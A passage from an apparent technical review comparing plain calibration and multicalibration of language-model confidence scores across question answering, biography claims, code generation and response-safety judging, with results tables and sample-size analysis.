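| TruthfulQA | 0.4762 | 0.2043 | 0.2036 | 0.2047 | 0.2016 | 1.0% | 0.0437 |
| MathQA | 0.3767 | 0.1728 | 0.1727 | 0.1728 | 0.1727 | 0.0% | 0.0047 |
| TriviaQA | 0.2802 | 0.2026 | 0.2008 | 0.1976 | 0.1974 | 1.7% | 0.0308 |

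On MMLU, LS achieved 97% of IGLB's improvement over the raw score without using groups. On the other question sets, the better of the two plain methods achieved between 96% and 101% of IGLB's improvement. This comparison slightly favours plain calibration, because the better plain method was picked after seeing the test results. When compared only with LS, IGLB never did worse, but its largest gain was still only 1.7%.

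We can convert a difference in Brier score into percentage points of confidence. If two sets of confidence scores are both calibrated and one divides the answers more finely than the other, the difference between their Brier scores equals the mean squared difference between the confidence scores. IGLB's gain of 0.0027 over LS on MMLU would then mean that the clusters typically moved a confidence score by about 5 percentage points. A change of that size could matter to someone who relies on the score, although it is small next to the errors that plain calibration removed.

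The gain is as large as the spread between models only on BigBench. The other gains are not necessarily due to chance. Differences in the models' accuracy affect all the corrections alike, so IGLB could still have beaten LS by a similar small amount for every model. Checking this would require the difference between the two methods for each model, which can't be worked out from the averages and spreads.

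Detommaso and colleagues conclude that the plain calibration methods, HB and LS, consistently do worse than the multicalibration methods IGLB and GCULR. Their results mostly support this, but HB had a lower (better) Brier score than IGLB on OpenBookQA, and both plain methods had a lower one than GCULR on TruthfulQA.

The other two initial scores gave similar results. Across all three scores and six question sets, IGLB beat the better plain method in 12 of 18 comparisons, tied in two and lost in four. Its gains ranged from −0.8% to 2.2%. GCULR had the largest gain of any group-based method, 4.3% on TriviaQA with inverse perplexity.

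Using groups in calibration can also make confidence scores worse. With the True/False score, IGHB, the basic algorithm without protection against overfitting, had a higher Brier score on all six question sets than HB, which ignores groups. The increase was 2.6% on TriviaQA and 49% on TruthfulQA.

Detommaso and colleagues also measured how often the scores classify answers correctly when a score above 0.5 counts as a prediction that the answer is correct. On MMLU, the raw scores classified 49.6% of the answers correctly, compared with 63.0% for LS, 63.4% for IGLB and 63.8% for GCULR. Out of every 1,000 answers, LS classified about 134 more answers correctly than the raw scores did, and the methods that use groups added another four to eight. On TruthfulQA, HB was the most accurate method, at 70.0%, while IGLB reached 68.7%.

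### Corrected scores that were almost constant

The MathQA results are less of a success than they first appear. Every correction except IGHB more than halved the Brier score, but HB, LS, GCULR and IGLB all classified exactly 77.79% of the answers correctly, probably because all four put nearly every answer on the same side of 0.5. If so, the models were right on either 22% or 78% of the questions. The lower figure is much more likely, because each selected answer had the highest raw score among several candidates, yet these scores classified only 31% of the answers correctly.

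A constant score equal to the models' accuracy would have a Brier score of

0.7779 × 0.2221 = 0.1728.

The four corrected scores had Brier scores of 0.1727 or 0.1728, so they gave users almost no information beyond the models' overall accuracy. Neither the True/False score nor the clusters separated right answers from wrong ones, and no correction can add that information. The fall from 0.3767 shows how overconfident the raw scores were, but a provider could have achieved the same improvement by estimating only the overall accuracy.

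A similar calculation limits how informative the corrected scores could have been on other datasets. A constant confidence score equal to the model's accuracy has a Brier score of at most 0.25. IGLB's Brier score on BigBench was 0.2416, so it was at most 0.0084 better than the constant's. The limit is 0.0140 for OpenBookQA and 0.0246 for MMLU.

### Calibration within the MMLU topics

Detommaso and colleagues also tested multicalibration directly by measuring gASCE, the squared calibration error within a group, on the 16 reference topics of MMLU. For this test, the group-based methods used the language model's annotations instead of clusters. The table shows the unweighted mean over the 16 topics, the number of topics on which each method had the lowest error, and the results for three topics.

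| | Raw | HB | LS | GCULR | IGHB | IGLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gASCE | 0.091 | 0.032 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.041 | 0.023 |
| Topics with the lowest error | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Medicine | 0.0623 | 0.0547 | 0.0070 | 0.0069 | 0.0198 | 0.0064 |
| History | 0.0240 | 0.0239 | 0.0251 | 0.0250 | 0.0178 | 0.0195 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.0257 | 0.0349 | 0.0322 | 0.0321 | 0.0204 | 0.0300 |

The square roots of the means give the typical gap between score and accuracy, which was about 30 points for the raw scores, 16 for LS and 15 for IGLB. IGLB had a lower error than LS on all 16 topics, which is better evidence of a real advantage than the small difference between the means. However, the topics are not 16 independent tests, because the results for all of them come from the same four models and corrections.

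The groups may not explain that advantage. GCULR also used the annotated groups, but its error differed from LS's by at most 0.0004 on any topic, so its group adjustments seem to have had almost no effect. Detommaso and colleagues attribute IGLB's lead over GCULR to its stronger guarantee. IGLB is also more flexible because it can apply different corrections to high and low scores, which could have helped even if the annotations were uninformative. Running IGLB with a single group containing all the answers would have tested this.

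HB's mean error is high partly because of a few bad results. For ethics, law and medicine, the standard deviation of its error across the models was larger than its mean error. With four models, this is possible only if one of them accounts for most of the error.

Detommaso and colleagues write that every method reduced the calibration error on these topics, but LS and GCULR slightly increased it on history, and every method except IGHB slightly increased it on the miscellaneous questions. These two topics had the smallest errors to begin with. A correction that lowers scores because they are too high on most topics can make them too low on a topic where they were roughly right. Differences this small may also be noise, since chance produces some gASCE when a topic has few test answers.

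### Four question sets and a reasoning model

Fedorova and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer questions from MMLU, MMLU-Pro, TriviaQA and PopQA, with its reasoning mode on and no access to reference documents. The prompts for the two multiple-choice sets included a few worked examples, while the prompts for the other two only asked the model to reason step by step. The researchers used separate samples to build the groups, fit and validate the corrections, and test the results. Each test sample contained between 2,938 and 4,126 answers.

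The comparison covers the raw True/False score, HB, and IGHB with topic clusters, with the ten groups based on reasoning traces, and with both. The table gives Brier scores on the test samples, with standard errors of 0.003 or 0.004 for the corrected scores. The second row follows from the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, which was 83.3% on MMLU, 75.4% on MMLU-Pro, 62.0% on TriviaQA and 21.1% on PopQA.

| Score | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
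|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Constant equal to the accuracy | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| HB | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| IGHB, topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| IGHB, traces | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| IGHB, topics and traces | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Plain calibration still produced most of the improvement over the raw score, from 65% on TriviaQA to 86% on PopQA, but its share was smaller than in 2024. HB was barely better than a constant on MMLU-Pro, as it was on MMLU.

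The topics lowered HB's Brier score by 7% on MMLU, 11% on MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA, and 23% on PopQA. Adding the traces lowered it by a further 11.3%, 15.0%, 12.4% and 4.5%, respectively. On the first three question sets, the traces alone did nearly as well as the topics and traces together. On PopQA, the topics alone did better than the traces alone.

Fedorova and colleagues also measured gASCE within each topic. Each cell of the next table gives the mean across topics, then the value for the worst topic.

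| Score | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.106 / 0.382 | 0.216 / 0.534 | 0.115 / 0.328 | 0.274 / 0.748 |
| HB | 0.011 / 0.061 | 0.027 / 0.133 | 0.022 / 0.084 | 0.041 / 0.436 |
| IGHB, topics | 0.008 / 0.031 | 0.015 / 0.066 | 0.014 / 0.046 | 0.009 / 0.090 |
| IGHB, traces | 0.010 / 0.029 | 0.018 / 0.092 | 0.017 / 0.057 | 0.032 / 0.192 |
| IGHB, topics and traces | 0.010 / 0.030 | 0.014 / 0.058 | 0.014 / 0.066 | 0.012 / 0.096 |

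The benefit of topic groups is clearest for the worst PopQA topic. After HB, its gASCE was 0.436, a typical gap of 66 points. The model was right on only 21% of PopQA questions, so HB's scores were mostly low, and this was probably a topic on which the model was much more accurate than on the rest. With topic groups, the worst gap fell to about 30 points, which is still large, though the worst of 34 topics will look bad partly by chance.

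HB's error within topics also predicts how much correcting by topic can improve the Brier score. Each correction removes a squared gap, so the total gain should be close to HB's mean gASCE. The mean gASCE was 0.011, 0.027, 0.022 and 0.041 on the four question sets, and correcting by topic lowered the Brier score by 0.010, 0.021, 0.024 and 0.034. These figures agree well, given that the topics overlap and both measurements are noisy.

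The trace groups improved calibration within topics even when the algorithm had no topic information. Compared with HB, they lowered the mean and worst error on all four question sets, although the change in the mean on MMLU was no larger than its standard error. This is probably because doubtful traces coincided with overconfident scores on many topics. Correcting those scores was not enough on PopQA, where the worst error with traces alone was 0.192, about twice as high as with topics.

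### Why the later gains were larger

Both studies used the MMLU and TriviaQA question sets. On these sets, topic clusters lowered the Brier score by 1.2% and 1.7% in 2024 and by 7% and 11% in 2026, before any use of the traces. The published results rule out some possible explanations for this difference.

Fedorova and colleagues did not test LS, so their plain baseline may have been too weak. But LS never beat HB by more than 0.9% in the 18 comparisons from 2024. If LS had a similar advantage on Qwen3-8B's answers, most of the gain from topics would remain. Other plain calibration methods might have done somewhat better than LS or HB.

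The algorithm doesn't explain the difference between the studies either. Fedorova and colleagues repeated their experiments with IGLB, the algorithm that had achieved only small gains in 2024. With topics alone, its Brier scores were 0.127, 0.161, 0.181 and 0.109, all as good as IGHB's or better. Adding the traces lowered them by about 5% to 13%. Validation probably kept IGHB from overfitting in 2026, but it can't explain IGLB's larger gains, because IGLB used a validation sample in both studies.

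The answers themselves are a more likely explanation. In 2024, the researchers kept the candidate answer with the highest initial score, whereas Qwen3-8B wrote a single answer before anyone scored it. Qwen3-8B is also a much stronger model. When a model does little better than guessing on most topics, knowing the topic does little to help predict whether an answer is right. A stronger model can be excellent on some topics and poor on others, so the topic is more informative. The two studies also formed their clusters differently and used different labels for TriviaQA. No experiment changed these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

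The traces produced an additional gain by supplying new information about individual answers, which allowed the scores to spread further apart while remaining calibrated. Better calibration within topics cannot account for this gain, because the score that used only topics was already about as well calibrated within topics as the score that used both. On MMLU, where overall accuracy was 83%, the Brier scores imply that HB's scores typically differed from that figure by about 5 points, compared with about 16 points for the scores that used topics and traces. HB left 98% of the variance in correctness unexplained, and the combined groups reduced that to 81%.

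The 4.5% to 15.0% improvement therefore reflects both the usefulness of the traces and the effect of multicalibration. A fairer test of multicalibration would compare it with a simpler method that uses the same information, such as a logistic regression on the initial score, the topics and the ten trace properties. Fedorova and colleagues did not include GCULR, which is close to such a regression and did about as well as IGLB in 2024.

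### When plain calibration is enough

More evidence on when calibrating by group is worth the effort comes from outside question answering. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) compared trained models left as they were with the same models after plain calibration and after multicalibration. They used five tabular datasets about people, two text datasets and two image datasets, and defined between 10 and 20 overlapping groups for each. Most of the groups in the tabular data were based on attributes such as race, sex and age. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times and recorded the largest calibration error in any group.

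On tabular data, multicalibration did not improve the worst group's calibration for simple neural networks. Models that were well calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated within groups too. Some theoretical work offers an explanation by showing that training a network to minimise its prediction error can produce multicalibration as a by-product, at least under idealised conditions.

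Multicalibration helped more with models that started out poorly calibrated, and with the larger text and image models, where more data were available. It was also very sensitive to its settings, and Hansen and colleagues often had to search through many of them to avoid overfitting. Two plain calibration methods, Platt scaling and isotonic regression (which fits a rising step function), sometimes did nearly as well. They have no settings to tune and take far less computation.

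Unlike these trained models, Qwen3-8B's True/False score was never trained on the correctness labels that Fedorova and colleagues used, so there is no reason to expect it to be multicalibrated, or even calibrated, from the start. The finding that some models need no correction therefore doesn't carry over. The strong results for Platt scaling may carry over better, since they agree with the small gains over LS in 2024. But the largest language model that Hansen and colleagues tested had 90 million parameters, about one-ninetieth as many as Qwen3-8B, and it classified existing texts instead of judging answers.

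Later work with a similar design reached much the same conclusion. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) mainly studied how to correct scores when complete labels are unavailable. For comparison, it also corrected ordinary models with complete labels, in 240 runs on four tabular datasets. Even a multicalibration algorithm didn't always reduce the error, partly because it was often small already. Models trained on incomplete labels started with larger errors and had more to gain. Platt scaling was also competitive on a set of online comments, especially for calibration over all the comments together.

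Whether plain calibration is enough depends on the groups as well as the model. Hansen and colleagues point out that almost any imperfect predictor fails multicalibration for some group, such as the set of cases it gets wrong. That group is useless in practice because nobody can tell whether a new case belongs to it. Trace groups approximate it better than demographic groups or topics do, because an expression of doubt often accompanies a mistake and is visible before anyone checks the answer.

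Before adopting multicalibration, a provider can check whether its groups need it. It can fit HB or LS, measure the gASCE left in each group on separate labelled answers, and subtract the amount expected by chance. If little remains, as in most of the groups that Hansen and colleagues studied in tabular data, multicalibration has little to correct. On PopQA, this check would have revealed a topic with a gap of 66 points.

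## Long texts, code and unsafe responses

A short answer is right or wrong as a whole, so it needs only one score and one label. But a biography can mix twenty true statements with four false ones, a program can run and still fail a test, and a response can be accurate but dangerous. Researchers can use the same correction algorithms for all of these outputs, but for each kind they have to decide what to score, how to label it and which groups to use.

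### Scoring each claim in a biography

In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) used two small, older open models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct, to write biographies of 8,541 people. The names came from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. A language model split each biography into short, independent claims, about 24 per biography for Llama and 35 for Mistral. Each claim had its own score and label.

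Liu and Wu grouped the data by five attributes of the person, which they looked up in Wikidata, a public database of facts: nationality, sex or gender, whether the person plays professional sport, whether the person has an entry in the film database IMDb, and how many properties the Wikidata entry lists. The number of properties stands in for the amount of information available online. Single attributes and pairs of attributes gave 77 overlapping groups, each with at least 5% of the test data.

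The three initial scores were the True/False score, a confidence rating from 1 to 5 weighted by the model's token probabilities, and an agreement score. To measure agreement, the model wrote four more biographies of the same person, and the score was the share of them that supported the claim.

The plain baselines were HB and Platt scaling. The group methods were IGHB and a version of GCULR that also fits an intercept and a coefficient for the initial score. Liu and Wu fitted the corrections on 80% of the people, tested them on the other 20%, and averaged the results over ten random splits. The table gives the Brier scores for all claims, then the gASCE in the worst group.

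| Model and initial score | Brier: raw | Platt | IGHB | GCULR | Worst group: Platt | IGHB | GCULR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, agreement | 0.475 | 0.152 | 0.148 | 0.143 | 0.058 | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| Llama, True/False | 0.274 | 0.157 | 0.152 | 0.149 | 0.060 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| Llama, stated | 0.177 | 0.161 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 0.067 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| Mistral, True/False | 0.237 | 0.174 | 0.164 | 0.161 | 0.071 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
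| Mistral, stated | 0.397 | 0.175 | 0.164 | 0.161 | 0.071 | 0.015 | 0.007 |

Platt scaling is the safer baseline, because HB never had a lower Brier score in the five combinations shown and did much worse with agreement scores for Llama, at 0.169. That result is strange. Those agreement scores cluster around five values and there were over 160,000 claims for fitting, so HB should have done at least about as well as Platt scaling. For the sixth combination, Mistral with agreement, two of Liu and Wu's tables assign the Brier scores to different methods.

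With Platt scaling, the typical gap between score and accuracy was about 2 points or less over all claims, but between 24 and 27 points in the worst group. GCULR cut the worst-group gap to between 7 and 9 points and lowered the overall Brier score by 5% to 8%, close to the 7% gain from topic groups on MMLU. GCULR guarantees only multiaccuracy, yet it had lower errors within groups than IGHB, perhaps because most of the error in each group was in one direction.

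For Llama, the agreement score had the worst Brier score before correction and the best after it. The raw agreement scores were probably much too low, because a true claim can easily be missing from another biography that mentions different facts. They still separated true claims from false ones better than the other two scores did.

The groups that gained most from the correction contained people with fewer than 25 Wikidata properties. Liu and Wu suggest that such people appear less often in the training data. Errors in the labels could also explain the result, and the labels are the weakest point of the experiment. Llama 2 7B Chat and a second model, not people, judged whether Wikipedia passages supported each claim. A true claim about an obscure person may be missing from a short article and count as false, and the corrected scores would reproduce that error. Min and colleagues had earlier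 found that automated checks of this kind approximate human labels well, but agreement on average doesn't rule out larger errors for some groups.

All the claims in one biography also belong to the same groups, because the groups describe the person. These groups can help lower every score in the biography of a little-known politician, but they can't help distinguish a doubtful date of birth from an obvious statement about the politician's occupation. Groups based on the type of claim, such as dates, awards or places, could help make that distinction, but Liu and Wu did not test them.

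### Guarantees for a whole text

A reader may want to know whether a biography contains any errors, but calibrated scores for individual claims don't measure this. If each of 24 claims had a 95% chance of being true and the errors were independent, the biography would have a 29% chance of being free of errors. Each claim would need a 99.6% chance of being true to raise that figure to 90%. Errors in one text are rarely independent, since a model that confuses two people with the same name will get many claims wrong at once. Multiplying the claim scores is therefore unreliable, and the chance that a text is free of errors has to be estimated from whole texts.

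Conformal prediction turns scores into a guarantee about a whole output. It finds a score threshold that would have given an acceptable result for a chosen share of labelled examples, such as 90%, and applies it to new cases. If the new cases come from the same source as the labelled examples, the result will be acceptable at least 90% of the time.

Mohri and Hashimoto applied this method to long texts by deleting doubtful claims. Suppose a provider has 99 labelled biographies. For each one, it finds the lowest threshold that would remove every false claim. It takes the 90th smallest of these 99 thresholds and deletes every claim in a new biography that scores below that value. The threshold that the new biography requires is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the remaining claims are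 all true.

This guarantee is an average over all texts, so it has the same defect as plain calibration. If three quarters of the biographies were about famous people, the guarantee would hold when 95% of those and 75% of the biographies of obscure people were free of errors after filtering. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that filtered texts were substantially less likely to be free of errors if their subjects were probably underrepresented in the training data.

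A threshold that depends on the groups can repair this. Let the threshold for a text x be Σ β_g g(x), with one coefficient for each group, and let r be the text's required threshold minus the threshold it gets. Quantile regression chooses the coefficients that minimise the average pinball loss, which is

(1 − α)·r if r is positive, and α·|r| if r is negative.

A small increase in β_g lowers the pinball loss at the rate 1 − α for each text in the group that still contains a false claim, and raises it at the rate α for each text that does not. These effects balance when a share α of the group's texts still contain a false claim. With α = 0.1, the guarantee is that 90% of the texts in every group contain no false claim. GCULR uses log loss instead and, by the same reasoning, it removes the average error from every group.

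Liu and Wu tested this regression on their biographies, with the claim scores as additional inputs. They also tested an iterative method that resets the threshold for one group at a time. With agreement scores and a 90% target, the plain regression missed the target by an average of 5.8 points for Llama and 7.3 points for Mistral in the five groups that later improved most for each model. Adding the groups reduced these errors to 1.9 and 1.7 points. In the five groups where the change did most harm, the average error rose by about 1 point. The group methods kept about as many claims per biography as the plain ones.

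The remaining errors may be mostly chance. Each test had about 1,700 biographies, so a group with 5% of them had only about 85. In a group that small, the measured share of texts without errors would typically differ from 90% by about 3 points even with a perfect threshold. On a second set of 683 people, the group methods did not improve the guarantees within groups, although correcting the claim scores by group still helped. Llama's biographies of these people contained 17,605 claims, but a method that evaluates whole texts has only 683 examples.

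Cherian and colleagues addressed the more practical problem that strict guarantees remove too much of an answer. In one example, they asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine, and a 90% guarantee required removing nearly the whole answer. Across their medical question sets, filtering at 90% with an agreement-based score kept only 24% of the claims on average. Combining four existing scores, with weights learned to keep as many claims as possible under the guarantee, raised the share to 39%.

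Their other method lets the guarantee vary between prompts. It aims to keep at least 70% of the claims and reports the probability that all the remaining claims are true. In the vaccine example, this probability was 63% and almost the entire answer survived. On the medical questions, the reported probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85%, and the method reached the 70% target for most answers. The reported probability has to be calibrated, and Cherian and colleagues prove that it can satisfy

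P(all kept claims are true | reported probability in I, prompt in G) = E[reported probability | reported probability in I, prompt in G]

for every group G and every interval I on a list, such as 70% to 80%. This is nearly multicalibration of a score for the whole filtered text. The difference is that their guarantee also averages over the possible calibration sets, so a provider with one unlucky calibration set can do worse.

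In tests by Cherian and colleagues, the reported probabilities closely matched the observed share of answers that contained no errors. The tests used 100 random splits, each with 2,354 questions for calibration and 500 for testing. There is less evidence on overlapping groups. Liu and Wu point out that the group experiments by Cherian and colleagues used only five groups, which did not overlap and all came from the same feature. A 63% chance that medical advice contains no false claims is also a weak assurance, because the reader can't tell from it which claim to doubt. Calibrated scores for individual claims would be more useful for this.

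### Programs that pass their tests

Correctness labels are better for code than for biographies, because a computer can run code. *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* (Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges, 2025) scored whole programs and labelled each one correct if it passed all the unit tests that came with the problem. Unit tests can miss mistakes, but they don't depend on wording or on another model's judgement.

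Campos and colleagues had three open models write ten solutions to each problem. The models were Qwen3-Coder-30B, GPT-OSS-20B and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The problems came from LiveCodeBench (1,055 recent Python problems from programming contests), MultiPL-E (2,952 fairly simple problems in 18 languages) and McEval (1,707 problems in 40 languages). When they split the data for fitting and testing, they kept all the solutions and translations of a problem together.

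The initial score was inverse perplexity over the entire output, including any reasoning. The groups were based on the code's length, programming language and complexity (or the benchmark's difficulty rating). Once the program exists, a provider can determine all of these with little computation and without querying a language model.

Campos and colleagues report Brier skill scores, which compare a Brier score with that of a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy q:

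skill = 1 − Brier / (q(1 − q)).

Skill is 1 for a perfect score, 0 for the constant, and negative for a score worse than the constant. The table shows the better of the two plain methods, Platt scaling and HB, followed by the least-squares version of GCULR and the two iterative algorithms. The last column gives the reduction in Brier score when IGLB replaces the better plain method.

| Benchmark and model | Raw | Plain | Least squares | IGHB | IGLB | Reduction |
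|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3 | −0.543 | 0.383 | 0.463 | 0.232 | 0.480 | 16% |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS | −0.075 | 0.237 | 0.721 | 0.412 | 0.764 | 69% |
| MultiPL-E, Qwen3 | −0.350 | 0.066 | 0.304 | −0.237 | 0.221 | 17% |
| MultiPL-E, GPT-OSS | −2.073 | 0.069 | 0.115 | −1.856 | 0.103 | 4% |
| MultiPL-E, DeepSeek | −1.634 | 0.125 | 0.242 | −0.747 | 0.151 | 3% |
| McEval, Qwen3 | −0.243 | 0.160 | 0.297 | −0.122 | 0.317 | 19% |
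| McEval, GPT-OSS | −0.228 | 0.097 | 0.251 | −0.038 | 0.258 | 18% |
| McEval, DeepSeek | −0.670 | 0.112 | 0.447 | −0.039 | 0.479 | 41% |

IGLB beat the better plain method in all eight cases, with an average gain of 0.19 in skill score. Its gains were usually larger than those from topic groups on short answers. The abstract gives a gain of 0.37 over the plain baselines, far above this average. The least-squares regression did about as well as IGLB, with an average gain of 0.20, even though it is designed only for multiaccuracy.

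The largest gain, for GPT-OSS on LiveCodeBench, probably has a trivial cause. The model failed mainly by producing no executable code. When Campos and colleagues left out those outputs, 90.8% of its programs were correct. Groups based on code length can pick out empty outputs, but a provider can detect a missing program without a confidence score. Without this case, IGLB's average gain falls to 0.14.

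Empty outputs don't explain the whole difference between HB and IGLB. The researchers repeated the comparison for Qwen3 on the same benchmark, using only outputs that contained code. HB had a skill of 0.278 and IGLB had 0.416, so IGLB's Brier score was 19% lower.

The same test compared the full inverse perplexity with versions that used only the code tokens or only the last 40 tokens. HB's skill was 0.119 with the code tokens and 0.046 with the last 40, so the reasoning or explanation around the code seems to carry useful information. IGLB's skill was 0.377 and 0.358, respectively, so its groups made up for much of the weakness of the poorer scores.

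IGHB did worse than plain calibration in seven of the eight cases and worse than a constant in six. The algorithm probably stopped far too early. Campos and colleagues used a grid with 20 steps and set the tolerance α to 1/20, which allows a group with half of the programs to keep a typical gap of about 32 points. Overfitting is an unlikely reason because IGHB barely changed some of the scores.

GCULR also did surprisingly badly, with negative skill in four cases, although it classified programs as right or wrong about as well as the least-squares version. A regression that had minimised the log loss would rarely do worse than a constant prediction, so the implementation may have been at fault. These two failures are weak evidence about the methods themselves.

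Campos and colleagues tested which groups mattered on McEval by removing one kind at a time. Programming language helped most and complexity least, but using all three kinds together worked best. For Qwen3, the clearest improvement was on Rust, where IGLB lowered gASCE from 0.250 after Platt scaling (a typical gap of 50 points) to 0.036 (19 points). IGLB did not help on Lua, where the error was 0.033, compared with 0.031 after Platt scaling.

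Such results for single languages are uncertain because McEval has only about 43 problems per language, even before the split, and ten solutions to the same problem are far from independent. The experiment also covers only single functions. Campos and colleagues caution that results may differ for other tasks, such as repairing a program or working in a large codebase.

Evidence from everyday programming is less encouraging for plain calibration. *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* used more than 24 million interactions from real programming editors, labelling each suggestion by whether the developer accepted it. A single Platt scaling for everyone did not consistently make the scores more useful, but a separate correction for each developer could help when that developer had supplied enough data. This treats each developer as a group, and the groups don't overlap.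 Acceptance is a doubtful substitute for correctness, since developers can accept faulty code or reject good code that doesn't suit them. The correction may therefore partly reflect how easily each person accepts suggestions. In a related design study, 153 professional developers tended to prefer coloured signals to numbers, so users may see even a well-calibrated score only as one of a few colours.

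### Unsafe responses

Confidence scores can estimate properties other than truth. Fedorova and colleagues also estimated the probability that a response is unsafe, using BeaverTails, a collection of user requests and responses that people labeled for safety. Qwen3-8B read each request with its existing response and reasoned about whether the response was safe. A True/False score from a separate call supplied the initial probability.

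The traces in this experiment came from a judge, whereas those in the question-answering experiments came from the model that wrote the answer. A provider could use a judge's traces even when the original model's reasoning is hidden, but would have to run the judge on every response.

The researchers formed topics from embeddings of the requests and had Gemma4-31B answer the same ten questions about each trace as before. They then added five questions about safety reasoning:

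- whether the trace distinguishes the user's request from the response
- whether it distinguishes discussing a harmful activity from giving practical help with it
- whether it describes a concrete way in which the response could cause harm
- whether it considers if a refusal or warning changes the safety of the rest of the response
- whether its judgement depends on an assumption about intent, authorisation, audience or context.

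The data contained 15,461 pairs, of which 4,680 served as the test sample. All the corrections used IGHB.

| Groups | Brier score | Mean topic gASCE | Worst topic gASCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw score) | 0.166 | 0.047 | 0.552 |
| Topics | 0.107 | 0.011 | 0.068 |
| Ten trace questions | 0.118 | 0.019 | 0.214 |
| Topics and ten trace questions | 0.106 | 0.010 | 0.062 |
| Fifteen trace questions | 0.108 | 0.016 | 0.177 |
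| Topics and fifteen trace questions | 0.102 | 0.010 | 0.106 |

Adding the ten general questions to the topics lowered the Brier score by only 1%, much less than on short answers. The judge's doubts may be less informative here because they concern a text it did not write. With the five safety questions, the reduction was about 5%. The standard errors of the Brier scores are 0.003, though all the methods again used the same test responses.

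The questions have to suit the task, and some of the new ones may have contributed very little. The annotator answered yes to the question about distinguishing request from response for 4,399 traces, or 94% of the test sample if the count refers to that sample. A group that large is almost the same as the full set of responses. The question about concrete harm, with a yes for 1,250 traces, could separate the responses much better.

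The added questions may also worsen calibration in the worst topic. The gASCE there rose from 0.068 with topics alone to 0.106 with topics and all fifteen questions, which means the typical gap grew from 26 to 33 points. The standard errors are about 0.02, so this could be chance. But a provider that blocks responses above a certain risk would care more about a topic with badly wrong scores than about a slightly lower average error.

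Fedorova and colleagues did not run HB or any other plain calibration on BeaverTails. The fall from 0.166 to 0.107 with topics is therefore measured only against the raw score, and plain calibration might have produced most of it, as it did on short answers. They also removed pairs with inconsistent safety labels. This makes the targets cleaner but leaves out responses people disagree about, for which a provider may most need a reliable probability.

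## How much data the corrections need

A multicalibration algorithm estimates the accuracy of many small sets of answers. Fedorova and colleagues had 39 topics for MMLU, so ten score levels per topic would give 390 cells. Suppose a topic has 60 labelled answers that spread evenly over the levels, six to a cell. An accuracy q estimated from n answers has a standard error of

√(q(1 − q) / n),

which for six answers can be as high as √(0.25/6) = 0.20. A cell in which half of all answers are right could easily show an accuracy of 33% or 67%.

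Estimating a cell's accuracy with a standard error of 5 points takes 100 answers if half of them are right, or 56 if 83% are right, which is Qwen3-8B's accuracy. The average MMLU question belongs to 1.52 topics, so putting 56 answers in each of the 390 cells takes about 14,400 labelled answers, three and a half times as many as the researchers held out for testing on MMLU. Real answers don't spread evenly over topics and scores, so filling the rarest cells would take even more.

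IGHB, the basic multicalibration algorithm, searches all these cells for the largest apparent error. Even if the scores were exactly right everywhere, about 20 of the 390 cells would show a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors by chance.

Across the four question sets, the average trace group held 29% of the answers, compared with 3.9% for the average MMLU topic. This may partly explain why ten trace groups lowered the Brier score more than 39 topics did on MMLU. When the researchers split topics by trace property, the resulting cells were small again, and they left cells with fewer than 20 answers out of their charts. Even with 20 answers, an accuracy of 83% has a standard error of 8 percentage points.

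### Groups too small for the guarantee

The definition of approximate multicalibration allows each group a gASCE of up to α divided by the group's share of the answers. Since gASCE averages squared gaps between numbers from 0 to 1, it cannot exceed 1. With α = 0.1, the tolerance for a group with 2% of the answers is 0.1/0.02 = 5, so any confidence scores would meet it. The same is true for any other group with less than 10% of the answers, including a topic of average size.

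IGHB's stopping rule has the same weakness. A group with 2% of the data contributes at most 0.02 to the total that the rule compares with α, so errors in that group alone can never keep the algorithm running. The algorithm corrects those errors only if a larger group keeps it running and one of the small group's cells has the largest value.

For a group that makes up 2% of answers, limiting the gASCE to 0.01, a typical gap of 10 points, requires α = 0.0002. In the version by Detommaso and colleagues, the grid then has 5,000 steps, and the upper limit on the number of rounds, 4/α², is 100 million. If the calibration set has 5,000 answers, the group has only 100 of them, spread over about 5,000 cells. Many of the occupied cells will contain a single answer, so their observed accuracy will be 0 or 1. The algorithm can meet the tolerance on the calibration set by moving scores to those values,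 but this does not improve the scores of new answers.

The looser tolerance is justified because it lets the typical gap grow in proportion to one over the square root of the group's share, the same rate at which the standard error of an accuracy grows as a group shrinks. A single strict tolerance would require more precision than a small group's labels can provide. Evidence that the scores are calibrated for small groups therefore has to come from held-out tests.

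### Sample sizes in theory

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) works out how many labelled cases the best possible algorithm needs in the worst case. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026), which extends the analysis to predictions other than probabilities, requires the error to be at most ε with a probability of at least 2/3 for every distribution of the data and every permitted list of groups.

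Let ε be the permitted average gap between score and accuracy. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, plain calibration needs 1/ε² labeled cases, and multicalibration needs 1/ε³ if the number of groups can grow as a power of 1/ε. Halving the gap therefore takes four times as many labeled cases for plain calibration and eight times as many for multicalibration. If the error is measured as the squared gap, the exponent for multicalibration is 1.5 instead of 3, but the rate is the same, because halving the gap divides its square by four and 4^1.5 is 8.

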